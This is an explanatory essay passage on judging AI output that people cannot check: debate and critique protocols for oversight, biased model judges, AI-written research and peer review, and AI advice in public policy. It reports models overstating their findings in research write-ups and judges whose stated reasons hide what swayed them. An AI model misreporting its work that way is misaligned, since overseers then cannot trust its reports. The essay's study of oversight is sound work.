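*Prover-estimator debate*, proposed in 2025, still narrows the dispute to smaller claims but changes the critic's task. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true instead of looking for the flaw. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can assign low probabilities and Alice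 loses because she can't reliably show that any particular one is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computation than Alice uses.

The drawback is that Alice will also lose with some correct arguments. A proof might need all of its 100 steps to hold, with independent doubts about each. If Bob gives every step a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 90% chance. If he gives every step 99%, the conclusion drops to about 37%. Nobody can judge fuzzy claims finely enough to tell those two cases apart, so the protocol rejects arguments that depend on such small differences. Alice can win only with a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. Stability proved hard to define, and an earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it used the wrong definition.

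A board could apply the same caution without a protocol. If a report's case for closing Northside depends on a long series of estimates and fails when each is made slightly less certain, the board has good reason not to act on it, even if nobody can identify the faulty estimate.

### Surviving every critic within a budget

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called *critique-resilient correctness* for answers that people can no longer mark. An answer meets the standard, relative to a set of critics and a judge with a fixed budget, if no critic produces an objection that the judge upholds within that budget. A critic has to supply a *witness*, a short piece of evidence such as a counterexample or a faulty line of algebra, which the judge can check without working through the rest of the answer. A critic can also win by showing that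 the answer skips steps the judge would need.

The researchers tried this in mathematics. Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas, 352 in all, and answered one another's questions. Other models ruled on the objections, and people with advanced degrees settled the cases where those models disagreed. The models' scores agreed well with their results in ordinary mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering, ranked the models almost exactly as the human judges did. It did better than most of the model judges in the debate experiments, perhaps because each ruling concerned one specific alleged mistake.

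An upheld objection shows that the answer is wrong, as long as the judge never upholds a bad one. Survival shows only that these critics found nothing. How much that is worth depends on how good they are at finding mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is correct before anyone criticises it, and $d$ the share of wrong answers in which the critics find a checkable flaw. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, then

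$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{survived})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, surviving criticism raises that chance to 91% when critics catch nine in ten wrong answers, but only to 53% when they catch one in ten. Surviving criticism is therefore strong evidence only in subjects where critics catch most wrong answers.

In mathematics, Marro and colleagues found that 4.2% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so their critics missed a mistake in at least one answer in each of those pairs. For pairs of answers from the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. Neither figure includes mistakes that both models made.

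The method assumes that wrong answers usually contain a flaw somebody can show briefly. Marro and colleagues say that only some fields fully satisfy this assumption, and they warn against stretching the method to ethics or policy analysis, where it may not hold. The assumption fails for the most important line in the Northside report, "the longer journeys would cost no lives". If that claim is false, nobody can point to a patient and show that they would have lived with a shorter journey, so the claim might survive a hundred critics.

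### Treating a conversation as a proof

Someone using a chatbot usually has one model to question and no opposing debater. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such questioning can justify belief. They borrow from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover who may be lying.

In one example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that must hold, such as each speaker being free at the right time, then picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule fails the check, the organiser rejects the claim. If it passes, the organiser has a little more evidence for the claim and draws again. Because the draws are random, nothing the model says can change the odds of picking a requirement that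 the schedule breaks.

Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes one round with probability at most

$$\bar q=1-c(1-q)$$

and passes $n$ rounds with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. The organiser accepts once this falls below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%.

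Random checking can take many rounds. With 100 requirements, a single conflict and an organiser who is right 90% of the time, it takes 332 passed random checks to reduce the chance of missing the conflict to 5%. Going through the entire list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict only about 1% of the time, if the organiser's slips were independent. Random checking is worthwhile when each check has a good chance of exposing any error. For example, a quick test for the multiplication of two large tables of numbers exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume figures for human reliability and calculate that five such tests would let a wrong result through at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person who redid the whole multiplication.

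The procedure guarantees a limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses. But someone has to justify the values of $q$ and $c$ for the task, and $c$ must hold even if the model presents accurate information in a confusing way. The claim must also be definitely true or false, which excludes contested judgements. A machine-checked proof comes close to the ideal because the checker makes almost no mistakes.

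Most questions that people ask chatbots produce no evidence under these rules. A reply counts as evidence only if it leads to a check that a false claim would have a known chance of failing. A board member could ask twenty follow-up questions about the merger and get twenty sensible replies without reaching such a check.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues show how unreliable questioning can be when one model questions another freely, without random checks or a set threshold. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of another model's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the same model's correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones. Acceptance was therefore good evidence of a correct answer on the first test but no evidence of one on the second. A user who saw only the conversations might not have noticed the difference.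 No people took part, so it is still unknown how reliably a human would carry out the checks.

### What the judge still has to supply

All these methods end by giving a judge a small question, and the answer may still be a matter of opinion. A debate about Northside might narrow to whether a closure in another city is a fair comparison. That city had better roads but older residents, and health economists could disagree about how much these differences matter. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods assume one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. They think splitting a problem up is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research. Earlier experiments give some reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues report that in a 2020 study where each judge saw only one step of an argument, judgements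 of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Combining judgments about the parts into a judgment about the whole is a further problem. In a logical argument, the conclusion follows if every part is true, but in a safety assessment or a policy forecast, each part is only probable, and the parts may fail together. If a conclusion needs ten parts to be right and each has a 90% chance, the conclusion has a 35% chance when the parts are independent, a 90% chance when they are always right or wrong together, and no chance when no two are ever wrong at once. A judge could estimate every part's probability perfectly and still not know how the parts are related. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols don't deal with this satisfactorily.

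Labels of authority sway model judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose the better of two answers that carried invented labels. The models tended to favour answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as a human's, and both over those labelled as an AI's, but their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels. On factual questions, swapping the labels "2025" and "1950" between the answers changed GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, yet it never gave the date as a reason. A judge's explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether a label influenced its choice.

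Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, measured how the effect grows with the rank of the supposed expert. They gave 11 fairly small open models exam questions, each followed by a line stating which answer a person favoured. A DeepSeek model got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right without such a line. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student favoured a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did, while the model also became more confident. When the physician favoured the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points.

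On these figures, the model would gain on average from deferring to physicians as long as they were right more than about 48% of the time. In a debate, however, one side is always wrong, and either side can claim that a physician agrees with it. The physician label then carries no information, but a judge like this one would still follow it. These models were answering questions, not judging a debate, so the size of the effect could differ in a debate.

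Models respond to some signs of status more than others. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) found that adding a real or invented citation to a claim made seven models hallucinate more, but the prestige of the journal hardly mattered. Removing names, titles and journal references before the judge sees a debate would be an easy precaution, though the judge would lose the information that genuine ones provide.

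### Testing on questions that experts can settle

To test these methods, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. They choose questions that specialists can settle and give them to non-specialists, some working alone, some with a single adviser and some with a debate. This kind of test is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies somewhere between that of the non-specialists and that of the specialists.

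One way to read the results is to ask how much of the distance between non-experts and experts the method covers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with help}-\text{accuracy without}}{\text{expert accuracy}-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the experts' answers are all correct, debate closed about 19% of the gap in the study by Rahman and colleagues and about 28% in the study by Carro and colleagues. The single adviser closed none of it in either study. This is evidence that debate can pass on expert knowledge to people who lack it, though most of the gap remained.

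The debates about COVID-19 claims are weaker evidence about questions that no expert can settle. Experts could settle those claims because somebody had done the research, so the honest side could cite decisive evidence and only had to explain it. Nobody has equivalent evidence about how many patients would die if Northside closed. Debate relies on falsehoods being easy to refute, and this is the assumption that most needs testing, but choosing questions with known answers tends to select the ones where it holds.

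The answer key also contains any mistakes the experts share. In a test run in 1880, a debate that led people to believe in the aether would have looked like a success, because most physicists then believed in it.

The gap in ability between judge and model may be smaller in these tests than it will be when the methods are needed later. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Researchers can measure that decline while experts can still mark the answers, but after that they have to extrapolate. They have no marked answers to extrapolate from on questions such as whether the hospital's savings justify longer journeys for the city's poorest district.

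## What standing AI output can claim in research

Scientists also depend on claims they can't check themselves. Most readers of a physics paper don't repeat the experiment. They rely on the authors who signed the paper, the reviewers who recommended it, the teams that repeated the work and the people whose research later depended on it. A claim gains standing as it passes more of these checks, but they all developed when a paper took people months to produce.

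Suppose the report on Northside cites a paper that another model wrote. That model analysed 40 emergency department closures and concluded that longer ambulance journeys caused no deaths.

### Authors, replication and later use

An author's signature identifies who will answer for a paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) describes authors as people who take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness, and it leaves that responsibility entirely with the human authors when researchers use AI. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, takes the same position for academic work in general.

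Authors usually know things that don't appear in the paper, such as how many analyses they tried before the one they published. A health economist who signed the model's paper and accepted the blame for any mistakes would have a reason to check the work, but might not know enough to do so, such as which closures the model left out and why.

Rerunning the model's code on the same data is the weakest form of replication. It would expose an invented number but not a bad comparison. If the cities that closed a department already had better roads, the code will give the same misleading answer. Asking the same model to redo the study from scratch is a slightly better test, though it may choose the same comparison. A different team studying other closures by another method has a much better chance of finding the mistake.

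Results also earn trust when work that depends on them succeeds. A chemist who uses a published reaction as one step in making a drug soon finds out whether the reaction works. Hospital boards and other AI-written papers could cite the paper on closures for years without anyone finding out whether its findings are right.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether AI-generated research ideas that look good on paper turn out well. In an earlier experiment, experts who didn't know which ideas were AI-generated had rated those from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than those from human researchers. All the ideas were about language processing.

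In the new study, 43 researchers each received a random idea from topics they had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about the results. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or the model had proposed the idea.

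| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores fell significantly more and ended up lower on every measure. It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. The final difference is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not if each idea counts once, which is the safer method because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

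Current models may well have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. But the study also tested the human reviewers, and their ratings of an idea before it was tried were mostly only weakly related to its ratings afterwards. The AI ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting than the others once they had been tried.

### Accuracy by type of statement

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a system that takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then produces three or four reports in which every statement cites either a publication or the code for an analysis.

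Kosmos's developers took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. A statement counted as accurate if the scientists could reproduce it or find support for it in the literature.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count that fits the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
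| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The overall figure is misleading for readers who mainly want the conclusions, which tend to be interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even so, the pattern fits what makes claims hard to check. A scientist can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but an interpretation may not follow from its sources even when they are accurate.

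In one run, for example, Kosmos received data from a then unpublished study of why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. It matched the original researchers' numbers almost exactly and reached the same main conclusion, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also ruled out that the brains were making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that this conclusion couldn't be definitive, because the data showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast it was being made.

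Scientists who worked with Mitchener and colleagues estimated that a full run of the system did as much research as they would do in about six months. The estimate measures how much work the system does. If it is right, a laboratory could receive half a year's worth of interpretations overnight and still need people to find out which ones are wrong.

### Two studies that the original authors rejected

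In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

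The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dropped the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

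The reviewers found these papers dense and hard to follow, so polished prose wasn't hiding a weak argument. One paper was so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents supplied code that reproduced every number. Someone who repeated the calculations would have confirmed the numbers in a paper that its best-qualified readers thought worthless as an answer to the question.

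Other AI systems had also reviewed the agents' work and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with better data.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the model or software caused them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

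Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method. Epoch AI could check each write-up against a measured gain, whereas a reader of the paper on hospital closures has no similar measurement to check it against.

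### Peer review as a weaker signal

Peer review was an unreliable test even before language models could write papers. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent some submissions to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four. A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In mathematics, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while translating one famous theorem into a form that computers can check. All of the errors were minor and correctable.

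AI-written papers have already passed peer review. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three to a workshop at ICLR, an AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold before Sakana withdrew it as agreed. Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

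A single acceptance is weak evidence about the system, because producing another paper is easy. If reviewers accept 10% of bad papers, a developer who submits 20 bad ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to disclose the rejections.

A flood of papers that take little effort to produce also makes acceptance weaker evidence of quality for everyone's work. Suppose reviewers accept half of the good papers and a tenth of the bad ones. If 30% of submissions are good, about 68% of accepted papers will be good. If more bad papers arrive and only 5% of submissions are good, that share falls to about 21%, even though the reviewers are just as careful. In practice they would probably be less careful, because they would have more to read. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes the editorial boards of many journals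 as inundated with AI-written papers.

Some peer reviewers now have a model write their reviews. Pangram Labs estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of the reviews for the next ICLR conference in full. Detectors make mistakes and Pangram sells one, but even half that rate would mean thousands of reviews. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Both papers were bad, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it could judge quality or would have rejected anything. Marinov adds that a review is less credible when the same underlying model wrote the paper.

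Conferences and preprint servers have responded mostly with rules about disclosure and responsibility. ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models for its 2026 conference and held them responsible for the result. The preprint server arXiv went further in October 2025 and stopped accepting survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. The Leiden Declaration recommends that every mathematics paper include formal proofs where feasible and a section listing the tools its authors used.

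Disclosure of AI use has quickly become common in mathematics preprints. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% of preprints credited it with a substantial contribution. By late November the share acknowledging AI was about half, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect more honest disclosure rather than more use.

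Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. His essay lists what he used a model for, including finding legal precedents and recalling words he knew only by definition, so a reader can tell which facts might need checking. Disclosure on the closures paper would help in the same way if it showed that the model had chosen which cities to compare, though it wouldn't show whether the choice was good.

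### Who signs an AI result

Authorship combines credit for a discovery with responsibility for its correctness, and a model can contribute to the discovery but cannot take responsibility for it. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves both the credit and the responsibility for humans. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI puts its company name on its models' papers, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

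Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* answers that limiting authorship to humans is a political position and doesn't follow from a universal concept of an author. A post on Computational Complexity (2026) suggests a compromise in which OpenAI can be the author while only OpenAI has the model. Under this proposal, the model becomes a tool once the public can use it, and researchers who use it should disclose its role without adding the company as an author.

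Someone deciding whether to rely on a result needs to know who will correct it. The company that released it can do some of this, as a conscientious author would, and OpenAI did so after releasing AI-written papers on 372 open problems in October 2026. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had already withdrawn 3 proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

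It was less open about how it had got the results. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues also report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Failed attempts don't matter much for a proof that a computer has checked, because they don't affect whether it is valid, but they matter a great deal in statistics. If a model runs 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a discovery. Readers need to know about all 20 analyses, and a company that signs the paper can tell them only if it kept and read the logs.

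### Understanding, and the value of a correct result

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a September 2026 statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including Tao. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would study the solution, simplify it and connect it to earlier work, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers faster than anyone can do this work, and that the field will lose the habit of doing it.

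In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Messeri and Crockett describe a broader version of this danger, arguing that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand more than they do. A health economist who reads the model's clear account of the closures might feel able to explain why longer journeys caused no extra deaths, and stop looking for other explanations. Scientists may also think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or think a model's output is neutral when it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett base their argument on earlier research about how people rely on other people's knowledge. They didn't measure how often these errors occur among scientists who use AI.

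Other mathematicians reply that a correct result is valuable whoever finds it. András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) objects to the idea that mathematics has one right goal. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians already accept human proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

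*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof consists of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read all of it, but mathematicians had already proved many theorems that hold if the hypothesis is true, and those theorems now hold unconditionally.

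This reply works because a computer can confirm the proof without understanding it. When nobody can check an answer that way, as with how many deaths a closure causes, human understanding is one of the few remaining ways to catch a mistake. Someone who understands why rural and urban ambulance services differ might notice that the model mixed them up. The argument that correct results are valuable whoever understands them is right about the Riemann hypothesis, but it gives the board little reason to accept the closures paper, because the board doesn't yet know whether the paper is correct.

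If AI makes results easy to produce, researchers may have to earn credit in other ways. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show how someone could have come up with an idea. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes relying more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring mathematicians, instead of letting papers alone decide. That would also help outsiders, who use long publication lists as one way to identify experts. Those lists become less useful if a model can write the publications.

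### A hypothesis, a piece of evidence or a finding

People might treat an unchecked AI claim as a hypothesis worth testing, as evidence to weigh with everything else, or as a finding they can build on.

A hypothesis can come from almost any source, but it has to be precise enough for a test to count against it and promising enough to justify the cost of testing. A model can produce hundreds of hypotheses in an afternoon, which may be more than researchers can afford to test. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, testing one idea cost about $2,660 in wages. If one idea in ten led to something useful, each success would cost about $27,000, and if only one in a hundred did, it would cost $266,000. A model's past success rate with similar ideas is therefore more useful than an expert's impression of the latest one.

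Readers can treat a claim as evidence only if they have some idea how much more likely it is to appear if it is true than if it is false. The model found, for example, that the 40 closures caused no deaths. If that is true, a standard statistical test would find no effect 95% of the time. If the closures did cause deaths, a small study with only a 20% chance of detecting them would still find no effect 80% of the time. The result would therefore raise the probability that closures are harmless from 50% to only 54%, whereas the same result from a study with a 90% chance of detecting the deaths would raise it to 90%. Papers reporting the two studies could contain the same concluding sentence, so somebody has to examine the design to tell them apart. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked this kind of judgement when they presented weak negative results as findings.

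Readers also need to know whether the evidence is new. If the model's conclusion is based partly on published studies that the board has already considered, treating it as new evidence would count those studies twice.

People who build on a finding don't repeat the work behind it, so they inherit its mistakes. If a project depended on five interpretations from Kosmos, each with an independent 58% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be less than 7%. A finding therefore needs a check that is independent of its source and would probably catch a mistake. It also needs someone who will publicly correct any mistakes found later.

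Human work has to meet the same standard. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument had some problems, which he believed he had fixed, and it grew to more than 500 pages. For years, anyone who wanted to use the result had to trust him and his readers or check those pages themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal verification was completed in November 2026.

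A formal proof can provide an independent check within days, but more work remains. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI described its October papers as "the beginning, not the completion". By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the papers came with a complete Lean proof. Mathematicians could start building on those once somebody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, while the rest still needed expert readers.

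There is no such quick way to confirm the paper on hospital closures. Its conclusion could become a finding if other teams studied different closures, made fairer comparisons and kept getting the same answer. For now, the paper gives the board a hypothesis to test and, if a statistician approves the design, some evidence about the journeys.

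## What legitimacy AI output can claim in public policy

Suppose other teams confirm the paper on hospital closures, and everyone accepts that longer ambulance journeys would cause no extra deaths. The board would then have good reason to believe the model, but the decision about Northside would still belong to the board. *Legitimacy* is the right of a person, body or procedure to have its decisions accepted, which is different from being correct. A fairly elected government can govern badly and still be legitimate, and a stranger with an excellent plan for the city's hospitals has no right to carry it out.

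### Being correct and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund splits the case for rule by experts into three claims:

- Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
- Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
- Their knowledge gives those people a right to rule.

Estlund grants that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. He denies that this gives anyone a right to rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy.

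Governments force people to obey laws they may have opposed. Estlund thinks such power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. On his view, rulers can't justify their power by claiming to be the wisest, because reasonable citizens disagree about who is wise. Even if power went to people with a sensible-looking qualification, such as a university degree, their shared biases could do more harm than their knowledge does good. A language model raises a similar worry, because the board may be unable to rule out that it favours large hospitals. If every board in the country consulted the model, any such bias would affect them all.

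Estlund thinks democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to do better than chance. Tossing a coin would be a perfectly fair way to choose between policies, but few people would want to be governed like that.

John Rawls makes a related demand for *public justification* in *Political Liberalism* (1993). On basic questions of justice, citizens should give one another reasons that others could reasonably accept, and should rely on scientific conclusions only when these aren't controversial. Rawls had constitutional questions in mind, but other philosophers apply the idea to ordinary policy. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) extends the concern to algorithms, arguing that relying on opaque systems can make public decisions less legitimate even if it makes them better, because the people affected can't follow the reasoning or take part in it.

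### The harm of ignoring good advice

The opposing view starts with the people whom a bad decision hurts. Suppose an AI system recommends where cities should station their ambulances, and researchers give its advice to a random half of 200 similar cities. The cities that follow it average 80 deaths a year from delayed treatment, and the others average 100. A board that knows this and still prefers its own plan lets about 20 more people die each year. Asking what gives the system authority doesn't help those people. The board also exercises power over them when it refuses the advice, and many of them never chose the board.

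Joseph Raz's theory of authority, from which the argument for preemption comes, supports this view. Raz holds that an authority is normally legitimate if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following its directives than by deciding for yourself. He makes an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high. On his view, citizens can object to an incompetent electorate for the same reason a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence.

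The trial makes it very hard to defend ignoring the ambulance system. The board now has a duty to consider the system's output, but the board keeps its powers. Similarly, a pharmacist is wrong to ignore a customer's correct warning about a prescription, but giving that warning doesn't entitle the customer to run the pharmacy.

A legislature could go further and let the system station the ambulances automatically, much as legislatures let central banks set interest rates because they expect better results. The legislature would delegate the decision because of the system's record, but the system's power would come from the legislature, which could set the goal and take the power back. Estlund's argument allows this because it concerns where a right to decide comes from and doesn't require people to make every decision themselves.

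### When nobody can verify the advice

Without the trial, nobody could say that ignoring the ambulance system leads to 20 more deaths, because the system's advice might be no better than the board's plan. No such trial has tested most of the model's important claims about Northside. Anyone who argues that the board would harm people by ignoring the model has to assume that the model is reliable, which the board can't check.

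People also have to agree on what counts as a better outcome. Suppose that closing Northside would prevent 12 deaths a year across the city, because larger departments treat patients better, but cause 4 in the poorest district, where the journeys are longest. Some residents would call the net saving of eight lives an improvement, while others would object to making the poorest district bear the harm for everyone else's benefit, and even a perfect record of predicting deaths wouldn't show who is right.

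Unverifiable advice is also a problem for public justification. If the board tells a public meeting that the model predicts no extra deaths, residents can't assess that reason. But few of them could follow a statistician's reasoning either, so requiring every citizen to be able to check every reason would exclude most human expertise. It is more workable to require that people with the necessary skill, including opponents of the closure, can examine the reasoning and object to it.

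*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* defends this kind of public contest against proposals to have AI filter out misinformation. The paper argues that validating such a filter is circular, because developers must know that the claims it rejected were misleading, and knowing that requires a reliable way to identify misleading claims. Developers can also test only a small sample of the filter's decisions. Having the filter copy settled science doesn't help much, because the facts experts agree on most firmly are seldom in political dispute. The paper recommends relying on many human intermediaries, who pass information from experts to citizens and challenge one another in public.

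Developers can escape the circle when they can check the answer independently, for example by opening a record or waiting for a result. They can't do this on hard-to-verify questions, and public argument won't supply the answer either, so the argument from better outcomes loses its main premise. A fair procedure can still do some good. Residents can ask about journeys at rush hour, find out who paid for the report, and propose closing the department only at night, and the board can promise to review the decision after two years.

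### A chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship

A false claim can gain standing in a government without any new evidence to support it. On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme had circulated across the military, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) relies on CNN's account of how an analyst had produced the report.

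| Step | Why the claim could look more credible | New evidence about the cargo in CNN's account |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest | The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence | Only the chatbot's inference, which was wrong |
| The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report | Military officials routinely rely on that format | None |
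| The analyst circulated the report | Readers received it through official channels and may not have known how it began | None |
| The military planned an interception | Other people were already acting on the claim | None |

The chatbot's mistake was in what it concluded from the classified material, which may itself have been accurate. Secrecy can make a conclusion sound better informed while reducing the number of people who can check it. McIntosh (2026), in *Invisible Trust Markers*, blames the habit of trusting a document because of how it is presented. Readers who see a classification stamp or a familiar layout assume that somebody has already vetted the contents, even though a chatbot can now produce the layout in seconds.

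Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely and learned that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

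Before acting on an AI system's claim, officials need to know how likely the claim was to begin with, as well as how accurate the system is. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and an AI system flags 99% of those ships and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million ships, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only 9% of its alarms would be real. If analysts already had grounds to think a particular ship had a one in 100 chance of carrying nuclear components, an alarm would be right about 91% of the time. A standard report that gave only the system's conclusion would look the same in both cases.

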